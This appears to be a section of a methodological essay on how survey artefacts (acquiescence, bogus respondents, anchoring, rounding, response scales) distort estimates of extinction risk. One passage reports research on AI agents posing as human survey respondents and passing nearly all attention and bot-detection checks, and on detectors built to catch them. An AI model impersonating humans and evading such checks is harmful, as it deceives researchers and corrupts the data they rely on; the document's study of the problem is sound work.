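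The full distribution of answers is more informative than the mean. If a minority of respondents click at random, most answers stay at 0.1% and the rest spread over the whole scale, whereas if everyone shrinks toward a default, most answers move to around 5%. Repeating the question also helps, because random answers change each time and a stable default doesn't. When Enke and Graeber gave participants the same bag problem twice, the more uncertain ones changed their answers more, with a correlation of 0.30. Cognitive uncertainty therefore goes with some real randomness, but the correlation is weak enough that shrinkage could also have a large effect.

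Researchers can also test whether changing the default changes people's answers. Enke and Graeber raised the number of possible outcomes from two to ten while leaving the relevant probabilities unchanged. If uncertain people fall back on treating all outcomes as equally likely, their default should drop from 50% to 10% and lower their answers. The results were mixed. A catastrophe survey could run a similar test by asking some respondents how likely human extinction is and asking others to divide 100% among ten possible futures, one of which is extinction.

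None of these tests shows whether shrinkage makes people more accurate, which researchers can test only with rare events whose frequencies are known. They could ask respondents for an estimate, then for the chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and then for a final answer. Sensible shrinkage should bring the final answers closer to the known frequency, and it should weaken once respondents receive good data. The American teenagers who vastly overestimated their chance of dying within a year would have been more accurate with almost any default lower than 50%.

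## Agreeing, careless and insincere answers

People who try to answer well can still slip, misremember or hedge, while others don't try or have a different aim. *Acquiescence* is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Careless responding* means answering without reading or thinking about the question. An *insincere* answer is one the respondent knows is false, such as a joke, a protest, or a lie told to qualify for a paid survey. All three can produce the same "yes" in the data, but they need different remedies. For example, better wording can offset acquiescence but won't stop people from lying to get paid.

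### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

Much of the evidence on acquiescence comes from surveys about conspiracy theories, which usually ask whether people agree with a statement. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2022) reports six surveys in the United States and China that randomly assigned each respondent either a claim or its opposite, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Without acquiescence, the share who call the first statement true should equal the share who call the second false.

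In 52 of 53 comparisons, people endorsed a claim more often when that meant agreeing with a statement than when it meant rejecting an opposing one. When the two statements were exact negations of each other, the gap averaged about 18 percentage points, and some gaps were far larger. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails relevant to the investigation of Hillary Clinton's server, but only 22% rejected the statement that the director had kept this from Congress.

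Psychologists have suggested that some people say yes to survey questions because they are agreeable, some because they defer to the researcher, and some because they don't know the answer. The last reason would matter most in surveys about extinction, a subject few people feel sure about.

The usual remedy is to *balance* the items, so that half of the respondents get each version. Hill and Roberts assume that acquiescence shifts the two results equally in opposite directions:

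share who accept the claim = belief + bias

share who reject the opposite = belief − bias

The average of the two shares is then the true level of belief. In one survey, 24% agreed that ordinary people sometimes need to use a little violence to ensure a correct vote count, and 12% disagreed with the opposite statement. The corrected figure is 18%, so the bias is 6 points.

This correction can fail for rare beliefs. Suppose nobody believes a claim, but 6% of people agree with everything. Then 6% accept the claim and nobody rejects its opposite, so the average is 3% when it should be 0. If the gap between the two figures comes entirely from people who agree with everything, it equals their share of the sample, and it is better to remove them than to average. That gives 0 / 94, or 0%, in this example, and 12 / 88, or about 14% instead of 18%, in the survey about violence.

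The share of the gap that comes from a true habit of agreeing is uncertain. Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people acquiesced more, as older research had found. But the survey company had entered the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and when Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected this, the relationship reversed. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports new surveys from August 2025. On Lucid, the online marketplace that had supplied the original American respondents, the average gap was again large, at about 12 points, and people who claimed a postgraduate degree had the largest gaps. On a better panel, the average gap was only about 5 points and education made no difference. The most likely explanation is that many of Lucid's "postgraduates" had lied about their degrees and were clicking through the questions. So more than half of the apparent acquiescence on Lucid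 may come from careless or dishonest respondents rather than a habit of agreeing.

Another remedy is *forced choice*, in which respondents see both statements and pick the one they think is more likely. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, did this in 2020 and then asked people how confident they were. About 10% chose the statement that most scientific evidence shows childhood vaccines cause autism. Among them, 15% said they were "extremely" confident when that answer was listed first and 10% when it was listed last, so the follow-up question introduced an order effect. Hill and Roberts also tried a multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better.

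Forced choice has a more basic problem with small probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and someone who puts it at one in a billion will both choose "humanity will survive", so a survey has to ask for a number to tell them apart.

### When the answer is a number

Something very like acquiescence remains on a scale from 0 to 100, even though there is no statement to agree with. Hill and Roberts also asked people how likely various facts were to be true, from 0 to 100, and paid them for accuracy. Some respondents judged whether a quantity was more than a given number, and others judged whether it was less. The two groups' average answers should add up to about 100%, but in the United States the totals were between 6 and 46 points higher. The largest excess was on a question about whether the Trump administration had proposed to cut food stamps by more or less than $60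 billion. Each group found its version fairly likely, and the two averages added up to about 146%. When Hill and Roberts repeated that question in another survey, the total was still about 132%.

People may agree with a statement because they look for reasons it might be true and forget to look for reasons it might be false. They may also treat the question as a hint. A researcher who asks about a $60 billion cut presumably has some reason to mention it. Similarly, a respondent who has never thought of AI as a cause of extinction may infer from the question that serious people do. That inference can be reasonable, and if it is, the higher answer is sincere. But it wouldn't show what the respondent thought before the interview, or what people who were never interviewed think.

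The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to extinction. Most people knew little about these economic and political facts, so their answers could easily move in either direction. A survey could measure the effect directly by asking half of the respondents for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 and the other half for the chance that it survives. If the averages were 5% and 97%, they would add up to 102%, which is 2 points too high. If the wording affected both questions equally, it would account for about 1 of the 5 points.

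### The lizardman's constant

In April 2013 the American firm Public Policy Polling released an automated poll of 1,247 registered voters. In it, 4% said they believed that "shape-shifting reptilian people control our world", and another 7% weren't sure (The Washington Times, 2013). The psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that so many people meant it and named the figure in *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, a Slate Star Codex post that survey researchers still cite. He imagined respondents who forgot which key meant yes, went along with the pollster, were angry about a call at dinnertime, or enjoyed giving silly answers.

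These are guesses about roughly 50 respondents, and nobody called them back to check. Alexander wished that pollsters would add an even more absurd control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtract the share of yeses from their other results. This would be sensible within one survey if the same people gave false answers to every question. Subtracting the 4% from a 2013 telephone poll from the results of a survey of AI researchers is much harder to defend. Even in the original poll, the absurd answers didn't all have the same cause. Alexander pointed out that many of the 13% who said Obama was the Antichrist may just have been expressing dislike. Someone who detests AI companies might likewise answer "100%" to a question about extinction.

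Simple arithmetic shows why false answers matter so much for rare beliefs. Let *c* be the share of careless respondents, *y* the share of them who say yes, and *b* the share of careful respondents who say yes. Then

total yes = (1 − *c*)*b* + *cy*

If 5% of respondents answer at random, so that *y* is 50%, they supply every yes when nobody holds the belief, but few of the yeses when many people do:

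| Careful respondents who say yes | Yeses in the survey | Share of the yeses that are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 72% |
| 10% | 12% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

If the careless respondents favor yes and choose it 80% of the time, the 2.5% in the first row becomes 4%, the same as for the lizard people. Offering more answer options reduces the effect of random clicks, which add only 1 point to each option on a question with five.

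### Did Americans drink bleach?

In a survey published in June 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Americans how they were protecting themselves from COVID-19. Four percent said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach, 4% said soapy water, and 4% said some other household cleaner. Four percent of American adults is about 10 million people.

Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with the same questions and the same supplier of respondents, and again got 4% on all three questions. As checks, they also asked respondents to pick the word most closely related to another word, and to answer questions whose only plausible answer was no. In the first sample, of 600 people, 12% said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", which isn't a word, 12% said they could name every senator in US history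 from memory, and 6% said they had suffered a *fatal* heart attack.

About 23% of this sample failed at least one check. Among those who failed, 38% said they had drunk or gargled a cleaning product, compared with 1.3% of those who passed, which is still about six people.

In the second sample, of 688 people, Litman and colleagues therefore asked everyone who reported the behavior whether they had really done it and whether it was on purpose. Of the 55 people who reported drinking or gargling a cleaning product, 43 had already failed a check. Another 11 didn't confirm their answer or said it had been an accident. The one remaining person claimed to be 20 years old, have four children and weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih".

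Litman and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that every report of drinking cleaners came from a problematic respondent. They didn't ask the six people in the first sample to confirm their answers, and in the second sample they counted anyone who took back the answer as problematic, which guaranteed part of the result. Several of them also work for CloudResearch, which sells a similar screening tool. But other evidence supports their conclusion. Calls to poison control centers about disinfectants rose by only about 3,000 in the first three months of 2020 from a year earlier, and half of the calls concerned children under five.

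Some of the false reports were misunderstandings, not careless or dishonest answers. One person who reported drinking soapy water explained that their mother had once washed out their mouth for cursing. Researchers can uncover such misunderstandings with a follow-up question, but not with an attention check.

The false answers also created false correlations. In the first sample, dangerous cleaning practices explained 27% of the variation in health symptoms among respondents who failed the checks, compared with 3.5% among those who passed. Someone who says yes to every question will report both the practices and the symptoms. This matters for catastrophe surveys because analysts sometimes treat a correlation between answers as a sign that the answers are genuine. People who say that AI threatens humanity and that they worry about it every day may be expressing consistent beliefs, or they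 may be saying yes regardless of the question.

### Bogus respondents in opt-in polls

Both the CDC and Litman's team used an *opt-in* panel, whose members sign themselves up, usually to earn money or rewards. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) compared such sources with address-based panels, whose members are recruited by mail from a random sample of home addresses. They collected more than 60,000 interviews in spring 2019 from three opt-in sources, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and two address-based panels.

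The Pew Research Center called respondents *bogus* if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, gave several answers that had nothing to do with the question, or approved of everything. Between 4% and 7% of respondents in the opt-in and paid-task samples were bogus, compared with 1% in each address-based panel. Pew owns one of the address-based panels, but the other had the same rate.

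Many of the irrelevant answers looked like product reviews ("Great product"). When asked what they would like elected leaders in Washington to get done, 117 people pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington.

These respondents favored positive answers rather than answering at random, so 78% of them approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obama's health care law. These figures are partly circular, because respondents who approved of everything were counted as bogus. But even among people who took the survey more than once and didn't approve of everything, 80% approved of the health care law, compared with about half of the public. Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 percentage points in the opt-in samples and 4 in the paid-task sample.

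A bias of two percentage points hardly matters when the true figure is around 35%, but it matters a great deal when only 1% of people hold a belief, and the bias can be much larger in small groups. In an opt-in survey by the Pew Research Center, 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of those who said they were Hispanic claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes a more serious case, in which 20% of respondents under 30 in an opt-in poll called the Holocaust a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited sample, only 3% of young Americans did.

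The respondents most likely to lie about having a submarine license may also be the most likely to say they are AI experts. If an opt-in panel of 10,000 people included 10 AI researchers and 200 people who falsely claimed to be researchers to qualify for a paid survey, about 95% of the resulting "expert" sample would be fake. AI Impacts avoids this by inviting people who have published at major AI conferences, so nobody can join the ESPAI just by claiming to be a researcher.

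### What the usual checks miss

Survey researchers have several ways to find careless and insincere respondents, and each misses many of them.

An *attention check* is a question whose correct answer is obvious to anyone who reads it. The most common type is the *instructed item*, which tells respondents what to choose. Kennedy and colleagues asked people to pick "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84% of the bogus respondents did. Bogus respondents can pass because people who take surveys for a living soon learn to spot these checks, and people who give absurd answers as a joke may be reading every word.

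Researchers also check response times, on the theory that nobody can read a question in half a second. But 87% of the bogus respondents in the Pew study passed the speed check. Such a check misses people who answer slowly because they are watching television, and it may flag an expert who answers quickly because they answered the same question last year.

*Straight-lining* means giving the same answer to every item in a list. Checking for it can reveal people who agree with everything, especially if some items contradict others, but it misses anyone who clicks at random. In a catastrophe survey, the check could also flag skeptics who sincerely think that nuclear war, pandemics and AI each have a 0% chance of ending humanity. Deleting these skeptics along with the careless respondents would raise the average estimate of risk.

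*Impossible claims*, like the fatal heart attack, are good at catching people who say yes to everything. But people who say no to everything will always pass, and a random clicker has a 50% chance of passing one such question and a 12.5% chance of passing three.

Combining the standard checks doesn't solve the problem. After Kennedy and colleagues removed everyone who failed the Silver question or the speed check, 3% to 7% of the opt-in interviews still came from bogus respondents. Hill and Roberts excluded people who failed attention checks from their surveys of conspiracy beliefs, but still found large gaps between the two wordings. In the follow-up on Lucid, the suspicious link between claimed education and agreeing was weaker among people who passed all the attention checks, but it didn't disappear.

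Open-ended questions used to be among the best tools for detecting careless or insincere answers, because a written reply such as "Great product" reveals more than a click can. The follow-up questions in the bleach study worked even better. Of the 12 people who had passed the other checks and still reported drinking cleaners, only 3 confirmed that they had meant to say so. A catastrophe survey could do the same by asking anyone who gives an unusually high answer, "You said there is a 90% chance of human extinction by 2100. Is that what you meant?" To treat high and low answers equally, it would also have to check with people who answered 0%.

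### Who gets removed

The main objection to these checks is that they change the sample. People fail them for reasons other than carelessness, such as poor English, weak eyesight or trouble with numbers, and these people have beliefs too. The problem is worst when a survey about probabilities uses a probability question as its check. Respondents who can't say whether 1 in 100 is more than 1 in 1,000 may be paying full attention and sincerely worried about AI.

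Suppose that 20% of a sample have trouble with numbers and put the risk of extinction at 20% on average, while the others average 5%. The overall mean is 8%. If a check removes half of the people who have trouble with numbers, the mean falls to 6.7%. It falls only because the survey has stopped counting some of the people who gave high answers, so the researcher still doesn't know whether those answers were noise.

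Even a good check can remove more attentive people than careless ones. Litman and colleagues kept only questions that more than 95% of attentive people answered as expected. An impossible claim that 4% of attentive people accept by mistake would meet that standard. In a sample of 950 attentive people and 50 random clickers, it would remove 38 attentive people and about 25 clickers. This does little harm if the 38 resemble the other attentive people, but they may not. In the Pew study, people who described themselves as Hispanic made up 10% of the sample and 30% of the bogus respondents. Kennedy and colleagues think many of the bogus respondents who said they were Hispanic weren't, but some surely were.

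Defenders of screening reply that researchers can design checks that depend on attention rather than education, memory or cultural knowledge. Litman and colleagues used only very common words for this reason. Researchers can also weight the remaining sample so that it has the right share of each age and education group, but this only helps if the people who were removed think like the people of the same age and education who stayed.

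Keeping every respondent can also distort the results. In the bleach study, it would have led researchers to conclude that millions of people were drinking cleaning products. Researchers can at least choose their exclusion rules before they see the data, and report the results with and without the excluded people. If the median is 5% either way, it hardly matters whether they are excluded, but if the mean falls from 16% to 8%, readers should know that it depends on a small group whose answers are in doubt.

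The follow-up question avoids much of the problem because people can correct their answers instead of being removed from the sample. Someone who typed 90 but meant 9 stays in, as does someone who really means 90. But asking people to confirm an answer also hints that it was strange, and some may change an answer that was sincere.

### AI agents as survey respondents

Most of these checks assume that a careless person or a crude computer program will give incoherent answers. That assumption no longer holds, because AI can answer coherently. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that could complete surveys. Westwood reports that it passed 99.8% of the attention checks, logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines.

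This shows only what is possible. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a 2026 study that tried to measure how often it happens. Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey company Prolific, and colleagues examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about 16% of 400 responses did. Gordon suspects that old-fashioned scripts, not modern AI, produced the flagged responses, because most were of poor quality while the chatbots his team tested outperformed humans on nearly every measure.

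The low figure depends on the accuracy of the tool that produced it. In a test, Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. But Gordon's team knew which AI systems they were testing, and a cheater could use a different one. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger, although Gordon is a co-author and Rothschild used to advise Prolific. It seems that AI agents can defeat the standard checks, but that there was little sign in early 2026 that they were doing so on the better platforms. Gordon wouldn't make predictions even a few months ahead.

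For now, people are a larger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman says that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the payment. Litman found social networks where these people share advice on getting into surveys.

If 95% of respondents believed the probability was 0.1% and the other 5% let an AI agent give the 10% that language models typically gave on the ESPAI question, the mean would be about 0.6%, compared with 2.6% if that 5% had clicked at random. But the AI answers would be far harder to detect, because they would be coherent, stay about the same when the question was repeated, and come with thoughtful explanations.

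Survey companies have responded partly with better detection, such as Prolific's tool. Another survey company, SSRS, combines machine learning with a random sample that it surveys in parallel (*How Machine Learning and a Parallel Probability Sample Can Help*). The random sample gives it something trustworthy to compare the opt-in answers with.

Controlling who can take part is probably more reliable than trying to detect fake respondents afterwards. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) quotes Kennedy explaining that people Pew invites by mail can't open several accounts or take surveys repeatedly for money. The Pew Research Center (2026) considers polls that recruit this way "generally immune" to bogus respondents, though they face other challenges. Expert surveys that invite researchers by name have a similar advantage, but an invited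 researcher who is short of time can still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire.

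## Anchors and round numbers

Attentive, honest respondents who have never estimated the probability of extinction still have to give a number. The easiest choices are a number they have just seen or a round number such as 5%.

### The pull of a number seen earlier

*Anchoring* is the influence of a number seen earlier on a later estimate. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, by the psychologist Scott Plous, describes the classic demonstration. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 45% when the wheel landed on 65, and 25% when it landed on 10.

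Expertise doesn't prevent anchoring. In another experiment that Plous describes, real estate agents toured a house in Tucson that had been appraised at $135,000. They all received 10-page information packets that were identical except for the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 estimated the appraised value at $114,204 on average, and agents who saw $149,900 estimated it at $128,754. Only one agent in ten named the listing price among their top three considerations.

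*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, reports an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this means that about 80% of the people who saw the high number answer above the average of those who saw the low one. The effect remained large after a correction for journals' preference for positive results, but it was weaker or absent when the number was random or when people had an incentive to be accurate. Plous, by contrast, had concluded from early studies that incentives seldom reduce it. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, found a smaller effect than the early studies had.

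### Plous's nuclear war experiments

Most anchoring studies have asked about things people hardly know or care about. Plous wanted to find out whether a number could also sway people on a subject they had thought and cared about a great deal. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he distributed several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people.

One group first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. A second group compared the chance with 90%, or with 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their best estimate of the chance. A third group gave an estimate without seeing a number first.

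In every version, people who had considered 1% gave lower estimates than the third group, and people who had considered 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Plous calls the influence strong but doesn't give its size in percentage points. Whether the survey asked about the chance of war or the chance of no war made no significant difference. Familiarity with nuclear issues and concern about nuclear war didn't seem to matter either.

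This is the closest experiment to a modern survey of catastrophic risk, but its 1% anchor may not be low in such a survey. It is low for someone who would otherwise have said 20%, as many people might have about a superpower war in the 1980s, but high for someone who would have put human extinction at 0.1%.

### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In a later version of this theory, people move away from an implausible anchor until they reach a number that seems plausible. On this account, anchors have more effect on people with vaguer beliefs, because they find a wider range of numbers plausible. For example, someone who finds anything from 1% to 20% plausible would answer near 20% after an anchor of 90%, but near 1% after an anchor of 0.1%.

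According to the rival theory, *selective accessibility*, people asked whether the chance of nuclear war is above 90% look for reasons it might be that high, such as past crises that nearly led to war. Those reasons are still fresh in their minds when they give their own estimate.

Neither theory has done well in recent tests. If adjustment takes time, people who have less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. In one of them, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a certain number. Their estimates were 1,567 kilometers longer on average after high numbers than after low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly change this gap. It was a weak test, though, because people with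 the limit didn't report hurrying significantly more than the others.

Selective accessibility theory implies that an anchor brings matching information to mind. *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) found no evidence of this in five experiments. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, people compared something with a number and then named an example from the same category, and the anchor didn't lead them to name examples that matched it. Röseler and Incerti's team considers the theory falsified. But *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports that anchoring effects persist and are specific to the concept in question, as the theory predicts.

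The dispute matters for surveys because if anchoring works through lasting changes in what people recall, a figure they considered weeks ago could still affect their answers. If people only adjust from a number currently in mind, researchers can remove most anchoring by removing numbers from the questionnaire.

### Anchors in surveys of AI risk

Respondents may still have their answer to an earlier question in mind when they reach the one about extinction. That answer is probably a weak anchor unless they compare it with the chance of extinction. According to the blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, the claim that people's estimates shift toward numbers that happen to be present has not held up. The "2100" in a question about extinction by 2100 is therefore unlikely to affect answers much. An earlier answer can matter more if people use it as a starting point. Someone who has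 just given AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task may lower that number until it seems reasonable as a chance of extinction.

Numbers within a question can be stronger anchors. Plous cites a 1984 poll that asked Americans whether they would support a defensive system "able to shoot down 90 percent" of Soviet missiles and bombers. The 90 percent figure could have raised their later estimates of how well such a system would work. Examples can also lower answers. Karger's team got a median of 1 in 15 million from the public, and the list of rare events may have contributed to that low figure.

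Some surveys show participants other people's estimates on purpose. The XPT gave forecasters earlier expert estimates where these existed, and for extinction from AI, four of the seven were 5%. The AI experts and the superforecasters had the same list, so it can't by itself explain why the experts' final median was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The list may have raised both medians, but measuring that would have required a group of forecasters who saw no earlier estimates, like Plous's third group.

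Finally, many respondents already have an anchor before they start the survey. Anyone who follows AI news has probably seen Hinton's 10–20%, or the figure above 10% that Hubinger gave in September 2026. Leaving such numbers out of the questionnaire doesn't make people forget them.

Telling people to ignore an anchor doesn't help much. The review chapter *Anchoring effect* notes that estimates usually move toward the anchor even when participants try to resist it. Researchers also can't pick out the most susceptible people and adjust their answers. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues concluded from more than 50,000 estimates that there is no reliable way to measure a person's susceptibility.

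Plous recommends that people think of a second anchor that is equally extreme in the opposite direction. This is easy for a house that seems overpriced but much harder for a probability of extinction, because 0.1% and one in a billion could both count as the opposite of 10%. A survey can instead give different anchors to randomly chosen groups and no anchor to one group. Comparing the groups' medians shows how much they depend on the anchor, though it doesn't correct anyone's answer.

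### When following a published figure is learning

Some of what experiments count as anchoring may be learning, because an anchor can be good evidence. Someone who knows little about AI may be reasoning well if they raise their estimate from 0.1% to 2% after reading that researchers typically say 5%. The house prices in the Tucson experiment also carried some information, since sellers usually have an idea of what their house is worth, and the hints about the rivers were true.

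A survey can separate anchoring from a response to evidence by giving two groups the same number from different sources. It could tell one group that 5% is the median answer of 1,321 AI researchers and tell the other that a computer picked 5% at random. Any movement toward 5% in the second group is anchoring, and any additional movement in the first is a response to the source.

Another test uses two real estimates, such as the researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Everyone sees both before answering, but half see the 5% first. People who treat the estimates only as evidence should give about the same answers in either order, because they have the same information. If those who saw 5% first give higher answers, the difference is an order effect, most likely from anchoring.

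A respondent who adopts 5% out of trust in the researchers does believe it, so the answer isn't noise. But it adds little to what the original survey found, and analysts who treat it as a new opinion count the same evidence twice. This supports the objection to deference raised by a superforecaster in the XPT, even if deferring made the expert's own forecast more accurate.

A published figure can also influence later surveys if respondents borrow from it. Suppose researchers' own estimates average 1%, but in each new survey they give 80% of the weight to the last published figure. If the first survey's average is 5%, the next three will average 4.2%, 3.6% and 3.0%. A reader might think the researchers were reconsidering the risk, although nobody's own estimate has changed.

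### What a round number can mean

Survey respondents also round their answers, but not all in the same way. In 2010, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed inferring how a person rounds from all of their answers. Someone who answers every question with 0, 50 or 100 gives coarser answers than someone who answers 3, 40 and 98.

With Pamela Giustinelli, they later turned this idea into a two-step method. Giustinelli and colleagues first infer how a person rounds on each subject, such as health or the economy, and in each part of the scale, then replace each answer with the range of beliefs that the person would have rounded to it. The parts of the scale need separate treatment because about half of their respondents give finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% do the opposite. People also choose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5, presumably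 because they are thinking in quarters. For someone who uses only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, an answer of 25% could mean anything from 12.5% to 37.5%.

The same method gives different meanings to an answer of 5%:

| How the respondent uses numbers | What "5%" can mean |
|---|---|
| Only multiples of 5, including 0% | 2.5% to 7.5% |
| Multiples of 5, and also 0.1%, 1% and 2% | 3.5% to 7.5% |
| Only multiples of 5, but never 0% | Just above 0% to 7.5% |

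The person in the second row answered 5% when they could have said 2%, so their belief must be closer to 5%. The lower limit is therefore 3.5%, halfway between the two. The first two rows differ by only one percentage point, but the third includes someone who believes the risk is one in a billion.

Suppose five people answer 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 50%, so the median is 5%. If the person who says 1% rounds to whole percentages and the others round to the nearest 5, the group's median belief lies between 2.5% and 7.5%, the medians of the lower and upper limits on each person's belief. If the two people who say 5% never say 0%, their beliefs could be close to 0%, and the lower limit for the median drops to 0.5%.

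The method needs several answers from each person on similar subjects, because people round differently on different subjects. A short survey on AI may have only one question whose answer is likely to be near zero. In that case, the analyst can't tell which row of the table a respondent belongs in.

### Unwillingness to say zero

People who believe a risk is 0.1% have a good reason not to answer 0%, which would mean the event is impossible. But if they answer only in multiples of 5, the next number available is 5%, fifty times what they believe.

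Suppose that everyone in a survey believes 0.1%, and that half of them use only multiples of 5. If those people rounded to the nearest multiple, they would answer 0%, and the mean would be 0.05%. If they all refuse to say 0% and answer 5% instead, the mean is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

If slightly more than half of the respondents round 0.1% up to 5%, the median jumps from 0.1% to 5%. Random clicking would have to be implausibly common to have that effect, but rounding up to avoid answering zero could easily be widespread. The distortion is smaller when respondents round to whole percentages. If half of them answer 1% because they won't say 0%, and the other half answer 0.1%, the mean is 0.55%.

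It isn't clear how many people avoid zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the XPT forecasts on four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros. Many other respondents can give small nonzero answers, such as the half of Giustinelli's sample who answer more finely near the ends of the scale. This is a reason to doubt that everyone who says 5% about extinction is avoiding zero, but we would need to know how AI researchers in particular use small numbers.

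A survey could test whether a respondent's 5% for extinction reflects their belief by also asking about an event with a known, tiny probability, such as a fair coin landing heads 20 times in a row (about 1 in a million). If someone answers 5% for the coin too, either they can't judge such a small chance or 5% is the smallest number they are willing to use. In both cases, they may believe extinction is far less likely than 5%. Someone who answers 0.0001% for the coin and 5% for extinction can use smaller numbers but chose not to for extinction.

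### How much accuracy rounding costs

Rounding matters less if the digits it removes contain no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether those digits are informative, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

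They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They then measured how much this increased the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, for which lower is better. The average increases were:

| Forecasters | 7 bands | 3 bands | 2 bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
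| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The US intelligence guidelines on probability words allow about seven bands. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts this coarsely, untrained people's forecasts lost almost no accuracy, while superforecasters' forecasts lost a great deal.

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original errors were tiny. If a forecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bands, about 7.1%, raises the error nearly thirteenfold, to 0.0051, which is still small. A few questions with increases like this can also dominate an average. On the median question, rounding to seven bands increased the superforecasters' Brier score by only 10.2%.

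The lowest band, from 0% to 14%, is the most relevant to surveys of catastrophe. Rounding every forecast in this band to its midpoint worsened the superforecasters' Brier score by 85.8% on average. For forecasters as a whole, rounding worsened the score by 3.4% on average but slightly improved it on the median question. Many of these forecasters had probably been too sure that something wouldn't happen, so moving their 1% up to 7% helped their accuracy about as much as it hurt it.

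The ability to make fine distinctions doesn't seem to depend on being good with numbers. Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy didn't predict who benefited from precision once they controlled for overall forecasting skill. People randomly assigned to an hour of probability training, or to a team, benefited more. This suggests that AI researchers could learn to give more informative small probabilities, although most answer surveys without such training.

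The forecasts looked only about 76 days ahead on average, and about three-quarters of them were multiples of 5%. We therefore can't tell from the study whether anyone's choice between 0.1% and 0.01% is informative. Untrained forecasters lost little accuracy when every answer from 0% to 14% was changed to 7%, but that band includes probabilities as low as 1 in 15 million, which is more than six orders of magnitude below 14%.

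## Percentages, "1 in X" odds and other response scales

Respondents can only round to a number the response scale allows, and a "1 in ___" blank allows far smaller probabilities than a slider in whole percentages. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT, using a new format and adding a list of examples together lowered the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

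### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

Karger's team put some of the XPT's questions to 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. The graduates first answered in percentages, and both of their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalled wondering whether the team had learned anything by recruiting superforecasters and experts.

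The team then went back to the same people with a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" | Second answer lower by a factor of |
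|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Some later accounts swap the two odds, which would make extinction from AI more likely than extinction from all causes combined. Estimates for catastrophes that leave survivors also fell sharply.

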